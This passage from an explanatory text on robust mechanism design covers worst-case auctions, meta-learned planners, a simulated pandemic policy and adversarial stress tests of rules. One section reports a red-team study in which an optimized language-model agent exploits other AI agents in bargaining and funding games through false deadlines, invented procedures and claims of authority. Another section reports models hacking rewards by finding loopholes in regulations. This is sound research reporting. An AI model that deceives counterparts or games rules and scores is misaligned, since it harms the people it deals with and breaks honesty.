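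The extra bidder has to be serious, meaning that he values the item at least as much as the seller does. If the third neighbor is serious only with probability $p$, he adds $p/6$ to the plain auction's revenue, so he makes up for the missing reserve only if $p$ is at least one-half. The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* also objects that Bulow and Klemperer's model leaves out how the seller attracts the extra bidder. In many markets, an auction's terms affect whether people decide to enter it.

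The result also depends on how bidders' values are related. According to *Distributionally Robust Mechanism Design*, one extra bidder is enough when values are independent. When values are dependent and the seller knows only limits on averages such as the mean, no fixed number of extra bidders lets a second-price auction match the revenue of highest-bidder lotteries, a class of randomized auctions. The best of these lotteries earns at least half of what the unknown optimal auction would, while the best second-price auction guarantees no fixed share.

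Bulow and Klemperer's theorem still gives a guarantee to a seller who can't attract another bidder. Her plain auction with $n$ bidders earns at least as much as the best auction with $n-1$, and losing one of $n$ similar bidders reduces the best auction's revenue by at most $1/n$. The plain auction therefore earns at least $1-1/n$ of the optimum, the share Hartline reports. For two bidders, the guarantee is only one-half, though in the example the plain auction earns 80% of the optimum. Computer scientists call such a rule *prior-independent* because the designer doesn't use the distribution of values to choose it. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) contrasts approximating a benchmark in this way with the usual practice in robust mechanism design of looking for the rule with the best worst-case result.

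### Just outside the worst case

To find the rule with the best worst-case result, a designer first has to specify which populations are possible. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) show in *Robust Robustness* that the rule can fail completely if the real population lies just outside that set. Suppose a seller knows only that the median buyer values her item at $100. Charging $100 guarantees her an average of at least $50 per buyer, the best guarantee available, because at least half of the buyers will pay that much. But if the median is actually $99.99, she might earn nothing, because it is possible that no buyer will pay $100.

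In another example, a seller is sure that a buyer's value is between $50 and $100, and she wants to limit how far her revenue can fall below that value. The best way to randomize her price keeps the average shortfall to about $35. But if the buyer's value is slightly below $50, he never buys, and the shortfall rises to almost $50.

The median example shows a common cause of such failures. Economists usually find a worst-case rule by pairing it with the most difficult population in the set, and that population is often concentrated on a few exact values. Here, half the buyers value the item at nothing and half at exactly $100. The rule fits those values so closely that a tiny change in them ruins it. Ball and Kattwinkel call such rules "simple but fragile", and their results give reason not to treat simplicity as a sign of robustness.

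One remedy is to add every population within a chosen distance of the original set and find the best worst-case rule again. The designer must still choose the distance, but the guarantee no longer collapses when the population falls just outside the original set. In the median example, even a small discount helps, since a price of $99 guarantees $49.50 for any median of $99 or more. Some descriptions of a population don't need this remedy. If the seller knows the mean value and a limit on the average squared value, the best worst-case rule draws a price at random from a continuous range, and small errors in her information do little harm.

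The same distinction matters for pay schemes. A contract that gives a worker a fixed share of output keeps its guarantee if the employer is slightly wrong about what the worker can do. But if the worker has to pay to search for opportunities, the contract with the best worst-case result pays nothing below a certain output and leaves the worker no surplus, so a tiny rise in search costs can make the worker stop working altogether.

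Recent work aims to provide a guarantee while giving up less performance. *Robust Procurement* (2025) proposes that a designer first list all the rules with the best possible guarantee, then choose the one that does best in the population she considers most likely. This can raise expected welfare without weakening the guarantee, and it suits a designer who needs approval from a cautious regulator. But it excludes any rule with a slightly lower guarantee, even one with much better expected results.

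*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) studies rules that use only what the designer knows and perform equally well in every population consistent with that knowledge. Such a rule has the best possible guarantee if, in the worst case, the designer would gain nothing by getting people to reveal the characteristics she is uncertain about. As in Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, the guarantee covers only populations that fit what she believes she knows.

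### Training on many populations

A designer with a good simulator can instead train a rule on the kinds of people it may be applied to. Training on varied populations may achieve little by itself. Suppose the share $q$ of people who value the online course at 10 dollars is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A fixed price of 10 earns 2 or 8 per person, an average of 5, so an algorithm trained on both populations will choose it over a price of 4. But when $q$ is 0.2, the seller earns 2 per person instead of the 4 that the lower price would earn. A rule that could detect the population would charge 4 when $q$ is 0.2 and 10 when $q$ is 0.8, earning an average of 6.

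Variety is therefore most useful when a rule can adjust to what it observes. *Meta-learning* trains a program on many related tasks so that it needs little experience to do well on a new one. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) applies this to incentives. It cites work from 2006 that used a form of meta-learning to design auctions for loss-averse bidders. Those auctions remained effective as the bidders' behavior slowly shifted.

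In MERMAIDE's main experiments, a planner tries to steer a single simulated learner, much as a government might use taxes and subsidies to steer a consumer toward cleaner goods. The learner chooses among ten options 200 times and finds out by trial and error which one pays best. At each step, the planner can do nothing or intervene at a strength of 0.5 or 1, which raises the payoff of its preferred option and lowers the others by that amount. Its score is

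$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{200}\big(\mathbf{1}[a_t=a^*]-\alpha c_t\big),$$

where the first term is 1 if the learner picks the preferred option $a^*$ and 0 otherwise, $c_t$ is the strength of the intervention and $\alpha$ is its cost per unit. The planner sees the learner's choices but not its payoffs or its method of learning.

The planner consists of two neural networks with memory. One predicts the learner's next choice from its past choices and the planner's interventions. The other uses this prediction to determine whether the planner intervenes and how strongly.

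Training repeats a loop over 15 learners with different payoffs. For each learner $i$, the program copies the planner's current settings $\theta$, lets the copy practice on that learner, and adjusts it to raise its score $J_i$. The adjusted copy then plays again, and the program changes the shared settings so that future copies will do better after practice. With one round of practice, the two steps are

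$$\theta_i=\theta+\eta\,\nabla J_i(\theta), \qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\kappa\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i J_i(\theta_i),$$

where $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the size of the adjustments. The loop thus searches for a good starting point, not for one policy that suits everybody. The prediction network trains separately on the choices it observes, and all learners share it.

### How MERMAIDE did with new learners

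Banerjee and colleagues tested the planner on ten new learners, either immediately or after one trial. A trial was a full run of 200 choices, after which the planner updated its policy and the learner started again from scratch. The learners were either early explorers or steady explorers. Early explorers favor options they have rarely tried, so they experiment mostly at the start. Steady explorers pick an option at random with the same probability throughout. The table's first two columns show how many of the 200 choices were not the best-paying option when nobody intervened.

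| Trained on | Tested on | No intervention | MERMAIDE, no trial | MERMAIDE, one trial | Best other method, one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early explorers, 33 | Early explorers, 33 | 3 | 148 | 154 | 133 |
| Early explorers, 33 | Early explorers, 99 | 12 | 89 | 87 | 77 |
| Early explorers, 99 | Early explorers, 99 | 12 | 89 | 99 | 80 |
| Early explorers, 99 | Early explorers, 33 | 3 | 115 | 132 | 124 |
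| Steady explorers, 33 | Steady explorers, 33 | 3 | 133 | 138 | 122 |
| Steady explorers, 33 | Steady explorers, 99 | 11 | 37 | 37 | 38 |

MERMAIDE usually beat the other methods, which lacked meta-learning, the prediction network, or both. After one trial, a planner trained on the less exploratory early explorers scored 154 with new learners of that kind but only 87 with the most exploratory ones. Most of that 67-point drop was unavoidable, since even a planner trained on the most exploratory learners scored only 99 with them. By this comparison, training on the wrong population lowered the score by 12 points.

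The prediction network mattered most with unpredictable learners. After training on the steady explorers that acted most randomly, the planners without it almost stopped intervening and did about as well as no planner, while MERMAIDE still learned to intervene effectively.

MERMAIDE did worst when the new learners used a different method from those in training and there was no trial. After training on early explorers who made about 70 suboptimal choices, it scored 103 with the least random steady explorers. With steady explorers who made about 68 suboptimal choices, it scored 30, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of prediction network scored 68. With slightly more random steady explorers, it scored 8, about the same as doing nothing. The second group explored about as much as the training population, so the problem was probably the timing of the exploration. Early explorers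 settle down once the planner has steered them, while steady explorers keep trying other options.

In the opposite direction, planners trained on steady explorers did well with early explorers. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a planner trained on erratic learners works well with learners that are equally or less erratic. A designer who is unsure how predictable people will be should therefore include unpredictable ones in training. However, the resulting planner can do worse than one trained on the population it serves. Planners trained on the most exploratory early explorers scored 132 with the least exploratory ones, while planners trained on the least exploratory ones scored 154.

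MERMAIDE's test setting is very different from a tax or an auction. It has one participant at a time, so nobody's best response depends on what others do, and the number of participants never changes. The learner also doesn't try to influence the planner, although real people might act deceptively to influence a rule that adapts to them, as bidders do when a seller relearns her reserve price. The single trial is also a bigger requirement than it sounds, because it covers the learner's whole course of learning, and a government can't make taxpayers forget a trial and start again.

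### A simple rule for a simulated pandemic

A designer can also limit how closely a rule fits its training population by giving it a simple form. In the common-pool and network studies, researchers trained a neural network and then derived a simple rule from it. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, made the learned rule simple from the start.

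They extended the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic. In their simulation, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. each choose one of ten levels of restrictions, and the federal government pays subsidies of up to $55 per person per day. The probability that state $i$ chooses level $j$ follows a log-linear formula:

$$P_i(j)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_k o_{ik}\,W_{kj}+b_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $o_{ik}$ is a condition in state $i$, such as the number of infections, and $W_{kj}$ is the weight of that condition for level $j$. All states share the same weights, but each has its own tendency $b_{ij}$ toward strict or loose levels.

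People can read such a rule directly. The learned weights favor stricter levels when more people are infected, and looser ones when more have recovered or been vaccinated. They also favor looser levels simply because time has passed. Trott and colleagues point out that a designer might want to remove time as an input, since the date matters less than the state of the epidemic. She might never notice this dependence in a large neural network.

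In the simulation, federal welfare, a weighted combination of health and economic results, was 4.7% higher under the learned rules than under the policies governments had actually used. Welfare rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. The rules imposed stricter measures early and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment.

Trott and colleagues then changed how strongly infections and unemployment responded to restrictions, without retraining the rules. The learned rules kept their advantage under most of these changes and lost it only when both responses differed strongly from the original estimates. One reason is that the rules react to current conditions, so if restrictions work less well than expected and infections rise, they tighten the restrictions.

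This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that simplicity made the rules robust, because the test compared them with the restrictions governments had imposed, not with a neural network trained on the same task. The comparison was also easy, because the simulated governments repeated their historical decisions even when infections took a different course, while real governments would probably have reacted.

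A calibration error is also a milder test than a change in people. The simulation calculates the transmission rate in each state as

$$\beta_t=s\,\pi_{t-29}+\beta_0,$$

where $\pi_{t-29}$ is the level of restrictions 29 days earlier and $s$ is a fixed slope. The sensitivity test makes the response stronger or weaker, but the response to a given level stays the same throughout a run. Suppose people comply with a first lockdown, which cuts transmission by 40%, but are tired of restrictions by the second, which cuts it by only 20%. A test could cover a constant effect of 40% and a constant effect of 20% and still miss this change. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such fatigue. It also treats everyone in a state alike, so it can't show what would happen if the mix of people changed. They call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse the rules for real policy.

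Restricting a rule's form can guarantee one property for every population without protecting others. An and Du contrast auction networks that learn to discourage lying with designs such as RochetNet, whose structure rules out any gain from it. For a single buyer, such a network amounts to a menu of bundles and prices. The software picks the best option for the values he reports, so he can't gain by lying, whatever population he comes from. But the prices come from the training population, so the seller's revenue can fall when buyers change. An and Du note that the restricted form also limits which auctions the network can learn.

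### Choosing a strategy

The choice depends on how likely a harmful change is and how much a failure costs. With two neighbors whose values go up to $200, a reserve of $100 earns about $83, while the plain auction earns $67. If the top value falls to $100, the reserve earns nothing and the plain auction earns $33. The reserve is therefore worth using if the chance of such a fall is below one in three. If every failed sale also costs the seller $40, for example because she has to store the bicycle, the reserve is worth using only if the chance is below one in twelve. This threshold is lower partly because the reserve prevents a quarter of sales even when her information is right.

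If the population changes slowly and mistakes do little harm, a designer has little reason to give up the gains from a closely fitted rule. The bounds on revenue loss limit how much revenue a posted price can lose after a small shift in values, and she can correct the price later. Training on variety makes more sense when new participants arrive often, each one matters little, and their behavior soon reveals what they are like. It therefore suits a tutoring app with thousands of new students better than a national tax. The app can fail with a few students while it adjusts without doing much harm, and its designer can check whether new students resemble the simulated ones.

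Rules that assume little are best when the designer gets one attempt and a failure would be hard to reverse, as in the sale of a company. They also suit cases where she can't list the likely populations, because training on varied populations helps only if some of them resemble the people who arrive. But economists have worked out guarantees for such rules mainly in auctions, pricing and contracts. For a tax or a shared fishery, a designer may have no such guarantee, and the most cautious rule she can find may be a simple formula that responds to current conditions.

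A simple formula is also easier to explain to participants and to correct when conditions change. But people can exploit a rule they understand, as the phone users in Kenya did, so a simple formula is safest where understanding it doesn't help anyone gain at others' expense.

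## Stress-testing rules with opponents that adapt

Before a rule takes effect, its designer can estimate how much people could gain by exploiting it. She holds the rule fixed, trains a program to profit from it, and measures how much the program gains and how much everyone else loses.

### How the test works

Suppose everyone under a rule $m$ behaves in their ordinary way $b$, and participant $i$ earns $u_i(m, b)$ on average. Now let him switch to any other behavior $b_i'$ while the others carry on as before. The rule's *exploitability* from his position is the most he can gain:

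$$E_i(m) = \max_{b_i'}\; u_i(m, b_i', b_{-i}) - u_i(m, b),$$

where $b_{-i}$ is the behavior of the others. In the investment game with equal shares, a player who normally contributes all 10 of his coins gains 6 by keeping them, because he saves 10 and gives up a return of 4. The other three players lose 4 each, or 12 in total. The designer has to record both numbers, because an exploit that earns little can still do a lot of damage.

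Regret is the special case of exploitability in which a participant can change only what he reports. Exploitability also covers changes to when he acts, what he tells the others, and whether he takes part.

The best response is hard to find when everyone adapts at once. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing the other side's behavior turns a game into a problem for a single learner, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. They studied two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and measured exploitability relative to the score that perfect play guarantees. Taxes and sharing rules have no such score, so ordinary behavior is a more useful baseline for them.

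With more participants, the result depends on whose position the opponent takes. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes training an exploiter for each player in a board game and averaging the results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests a program that plays Liar's Poker, reports training a separate opponent for each seat to see whether position mattered. Position clearly matters for a sharing rule, because an average could hide a weakness that only the richest member can exploit.

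If a designer plans to retrain her rule, she should hold the retraining procedure fixed during the stress test and let the rule change. Testing a fixed auction would miss the 54% gain that a bidder made by misleading RegretNet's retraining.

### Why fixed opponents understate the danger

A designer who instead tests her rule against a list of known tricks or a set of standard opponents may miss weaknesses, because the list covers only tricks she has thought of and standard opponents may not look for weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained a program to play Leduc poker, a very small card game. A strong standard program beat it by 0.72 chips per game, but the exact best response would have won about 2.4 chips per game, more than three times as much. The standard program played well in general but did not adapt to this opponent's mistakes.

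Adaptive opponents nearly always find a weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of several methods for training programs to play a two-player game. An adaptive opponent eventually won more than half its games against programs from every method, and about 94% against those trained on a varied league of opponents. A pass-or-fail result therefore reveals little. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable by the usual definition. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it succeeds. A tax that a program can exploit after a hundred attempts is more vulnerable than one that takes a hundred million.

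### AI agents exploited in four economic games

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to AI agents that bargain, bid in an auction, trade and fund a shared project. The attacker was the language model GPT-5.2 with a set of written instructions. A search program rewrote the instructions, let each version play against a fixed target, and kept the versions that earned the most. It used only profit as feedback, with no list of known attacks and no judge to rate the messages. After five rounds of search, the researchers compared the best version with the original over 20 games each.

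In the bargaining game, two agents divide 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, so any deal leaves a combined surplus of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero. The table shows average surpluses against six target models, with the targets' results after a repair in the last column.

| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
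| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker earned about as much as an even split would bring. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 units on average and lost 25, although it could have lost nothing by refusing. GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 on average, although its result looks better if judged by the attacker's average, which stayed below 40. The two averages add up to only 26. If they come from the same games, GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 in each deal.

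The attacker's profits also rose against every target in the other three games. In one of them, a project costs 100 units and is worth 70 to each of two agents. The attacker persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to pay the full 100, a net loss of 30. The attacker's messages mostly relied on false deadlines, invented procedures and claims of authority. A filter that searches for known attacks would miss many of them.

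These attacks exploited the agents, not the rule they played under. The bargaining rules let anyone refuse a bad deal, but the targeted agents failed to do so. The results still matter to a designer, because participants with poor agents could lose heavily under a rule that is safe for those with good ones. To test the rule itself, she would make it the target of the attack and have the other participants behave as usual. She can also let all the participants adapt. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes training all the bidders in a complex auction, so that a designer can see how a rule change affects the auction and how much the effect depends on bidders' values.

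To repair the targets, Wang and colleagues collected the games in which each one did worst. Each target model summarized its mistakes as a few short rules, which the researchers added to its instructions. Against the same attacker, every target's average score in the bargaining game became positive, but all stayed below 10, and an even split would bring 20.

By then the old attacker had become a fixed test case, with the weakness adaptive tests are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most repaired agents also did well against newly optimized attackers, but a minority needed more rounds of attack and repair.

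### Searching rules for loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested rules directly using SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes, 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and 20 retell the invented regulations in fictional worlds.

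A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan for getting a high score, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model works out which actions the plan involves, simulates their consequences and scores the plan. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a written patch to close it, and later plans must comply. The first model writes 60 plans for each rule system.

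On the real regulations, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators later closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it discovered matched one of those loopholes.

Training accounts for only a small part of this success. Sixty plans from the untrained model, with no patches or feedback, covered 53.75% of the historical loopholes. The model may also have read about these loopholes, which news reports and policy documents describe. Such memories are less useful in the fictional worlds, yet the untrained model found 60.6% of the planted loopholes there, while the trained model found 52.1%. A designer can therefore start by asking a language model for many plans, which costs less than training an opponent.

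When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 for five of the real regulations, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches. The highest scores usually came early, and the loopholes became subtler over time. Later plans often relied on the same mechanism as earlier ones while complying with the wording of the patches. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on the share of loopholes the model eventually found.

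Forbidding one way of exploiting a rule doesn't remove the motive to exploit it. For example, banning one method of the tax gaming seen in the AI Economist would encourage people to find another. A tax schedule that didn't let people lower their tax by varying their income from one period to the next would remove the motive.

### How far to trust the simulator

The gain from a loophole in SocioHack is only a language model's calculation. To limit arbitrary results, Liu and colleagues fixed the rules of cause and effect for each system in advance. They also compared the models' judgments with people's. The model that matched strategies to historical loopholes agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. In 89.8% of their judgments, annotators accepted the simulator's account of which actions a plan involved. But when the simulator had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted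 its account in only 74% of cases.

The trained model might also have learned to exploit the simulator's quirks instead of finding real loopholes. To check this, Liu and colleagues asked the policy model which of two plans would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. That result is only weak evidence against this possibility, because training can fit a model's behavior to a simulator's quirks without enabling the model to predict scores when asked.

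None of these checks shows that the fixed rules of cause and effect match the real world. If a simulator underestimates how often an agency catches a scheme, it will report loopholes that don't exist. Language-model personas, likewise, may not respond as people would. Liu and colleagues treat the loopholes as hypotheses that human experts must verify before anyone acts on them.

The designer of a learned tax or sharing rule can avoid part of this problem because the rule is a formula. Ordinary code can calculate what everyone earns, as it did in Wang and colleagues' games, so the designer needs a language model only to suggest how people might behave.

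### What a search can prove

If an exploit still works outside the simulator, the rule has a weakness at least that large. A failed search shows only that one method, with one budget, found no exploit. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore calls its estimate of exploitability a lower bound.

Timbers and colleagues tested how much a search can miss by using it to attack simple poker programs whose exact exploitability is known. Their learned search found only 69% of the possible gain against a program that always calls, while a simpler search that used hand-written poker knowledge found 99%. Against a program that plays at random, the learned search found 99% and the simpler one 65%. A designer who used only one of these searches could miss about a third of what an opponent could gain, without knowing it.

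Using several methods reduces this risk. *Mean-Field Diffuser* prepares three opponents by different methods and keeps the result of the strongest. Even if all three find no weakness, the rule may still be unsafe. To be sure it is safe, the designer needs a mathematical proof or a rule small enough to check exactly, as Curry and colleagues did with small auction networks.

A search can also overestimate how much an exploit gains. If a program tries hundreds of strategies in a few noisy games each, the best score will probably be partly due to luck. The designer should therefore measure the winning strategy's gain again in new games.

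### Coalitions, false identities and departures

A search for one participant's best response misses exploits that need several people, such as when drivers triggered surge fees by switching off their apps together. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom describe a government that sells two radio licenses in a strategyproof auction. The auction gives the licenses to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner what its presence costs the other bidders. A large company would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single license. Two small companies would each pay $0.5 billion for one license.

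If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins. If one small company bids $2 billion, both small companies win, but the one that lied pays $1.5 billion for a license worth $0.5 billion to it. If both bid $2 billion, they win and pay nothing, because neither one's presence reduces the total of the other bidders' winning bids.

A single company that registers under two names can do the same without a partner. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002) that no auction for packages of items can both rule out gains from false names and always give the items to those who value them most. They also showed that a rule can resist either coalitions or false names without resisting the other, so a designer needs to test for both.

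The liberal egalitarian rule in the investment game is vulnerable to false identities because it rewards the fraction of coins that each account contributes. An account that contributes its only coin earns as large a share as one that contributes ten out of ten. Suppose three tail players have 2 coins each and contribute both. A head player with 10 coins and one account does best by keeping all 10. If he could put one coin in each of ten accounts and contribute them all, he would receive ten of the 13 shares in a fund of 25.6 coins and end up with 19.7. Each tail player would get back slightly less than he put in. Koster and colleagues prevented this by assigning the accounts and coins themselves, but a rule that is open to the public would need a way to verify identities.

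Charging a fixed fee per account doesn't stop wealthy members from gaining votes by splitting their tokens among many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos et al., 2026) studies voting rules that limit the power of wealthy members, for example by giving an account with $w$ tokens only $\sqrt{w}$ votes. Under this rule, a member with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes from one account. If each account costs one token to use, he can instead fund 5,000 accounts with one token each and get 5,000 votes. With twice as many tokens, he would get twice as many votes. The paper proves that whenever votes depend only on account balances and the cost per account is constant, a member can split his tokens so that his power grows at least in proportion to his wealth.

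Real people with verified identities can still cooperate. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two verified voters who support different projects under the square-root rule. If both voters split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project receives about 41% more votes than it would from its own supporter alone.

False accounts can also distort the designer's measurements of inequality. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people with 10 coins each, one of whom splits his coins into accounts of 9 and 1. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.3, although both people have as much as before. Splitting can also hide inequality. If one person has 30 coins and another has 10, the Gini coefficient is 0.25, but it falls to 0 if the richer person splits the 30 coins equally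 among three accounts. In a simulation, the designer knows who owns each account and can calculate inequality between people rather than accounts.

Participants may also leave. Suppose each small company in the license auction really would pay $2 billion for one license. Both win and pay nothing. If one drops out, the government's revenue rises from zero to $2 billion. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers bidders who create false identities and abandon some of them after the auction by refusing to pay. A thorough test therefore lets opponents join, leave and abandon false identities as well as choose their bids.

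### Exploits that nobody would attempt

A search with this much freedom can also find exploits that no human would attempt. Liu and colleagues compared their trained model with a method that combines and alters earlier plans. On the real regulations, that method's loopholes averaged 2.9 out of 4 for severity but only 1.9 for feasibility, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for the trained model's. Liu and colleagues attribute the high severity to implausible strategies with made-up details. A language model gave the ratings, so they are only a rough guide.

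Real people may also ignore feasible exploits, as the phone users in Kenya often did. A designer who blocks every exploit a program finds may therefore burden honest participants for no benefit.

Someone testing rules can rank exploits by the money, knowledge, time and cooperation they require. She can also explain the most worrying exploits to paid volunteers and see whether the volunteers can carry them out, letting them keep what they earn. She should run the same trial with AI agents that act for people.

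### A test plan for one sharing rule

Suppose the members of a club each receive 10 coins a month and can put any number of them into a fund that grows by a factor of 1.6. An algorithm trained on simulated groups of four has learned to divide 45% of the fund equally and return the rest in proportion to contributions. Each coin a member contributes returns 1.06 coins to that member in a group of four, but only 0.97 in a group of eight, by the earlier formula $1.6(w/n + 1 - w)$ with $w = 0.45$.

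In the training population, half the members are generous and contribute everything. The others care only about their own earnings, but they don't know the rule and contribute 5 coins out of habit. If they learned the rule, they would contribute everything if doing so raised their earnings and nothing otherwise. The designer wants the largest total gain for the group and, among rules that achieve it, the most equal one.

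She first lists the changes she expects. The proportion of self-interested members may rise from half to three-quarters, the group may grow to eight, and the self-interested members may learn the rule. She then tests every combination and re-optimizes the equal share for each. The table shows the average gain per member, in coins.

| What changes | Frozen rule | Re-optimized rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4.5 |
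| Mix | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Size | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sophistication | 6 | 6 |
| Mix and size | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Mix and sophistication | 6 | 6 |
| Size and sophistication | 3 | 6 |
| Mix, size and sophistication | 1.5 | 6 |

No single change makes the frozen rule worse than the re-optimized one. A more selfish mix of members lowers the gain, but re-optimizing wouldn't help because members who don't know the rule wouldn't respond to a different one. Greater sophistication helps in a group of four, where contributing pays. But in a group of eight, self-interested members who know the rule contribute nothing, and the frozen rule loses half of the possible gain. If the mix is also more selfish, the loss rises to three-quarters. Lowering the equal share from 45% to 42% would make contributing pay again.

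This example is simple enough to calculate by hand. For a neural network, the designer would simulate each combination many times, using virtual players for ordinary behavior and learning agents for sophisticated behavior. She should also test intermediate group sizes, which would show that contributing is no longer profitable at six members.

Next, she adds opponents that adapt, with at least two search methods for each position. In a group of eight where everyone contributes, a member who withholds his 10 coins gains only 0.3, but the others lose 6.3 in total. Registering a false identity is more profitable. In a group of four where everyone contributes, a member who registers an empty second account collects a second equal share and gains 4.3 coins at the others' expense. A slightly smaller equal share wouldn't prevent this, so the club must either verify identities or return the whole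 fund in proportion to contributions.

Coalitions and departures can give members a reason to contribute. In a group of eight, two members who pool their earnings get back 1.06 coins for each coin they contribute, so contributing is profitable for them even though it isn't for a lone member. If three of the eight members leave, contributing becomes profitable again for the five who remain.

After any repair, the designer trains new opponents from scratch and repeats every test. She then recruits volunteers for groups of four and eight and gives them clear instructions and time to learn the rule. Before she sees the results, she decides how large a loss would stop her from using the rule, because a failure is easy to explain away afterwards. If the volunteers behave as the simulation predicts, she can use the rule in groups of up to five whose members have verified identities, but should retrain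 it for larger groups.
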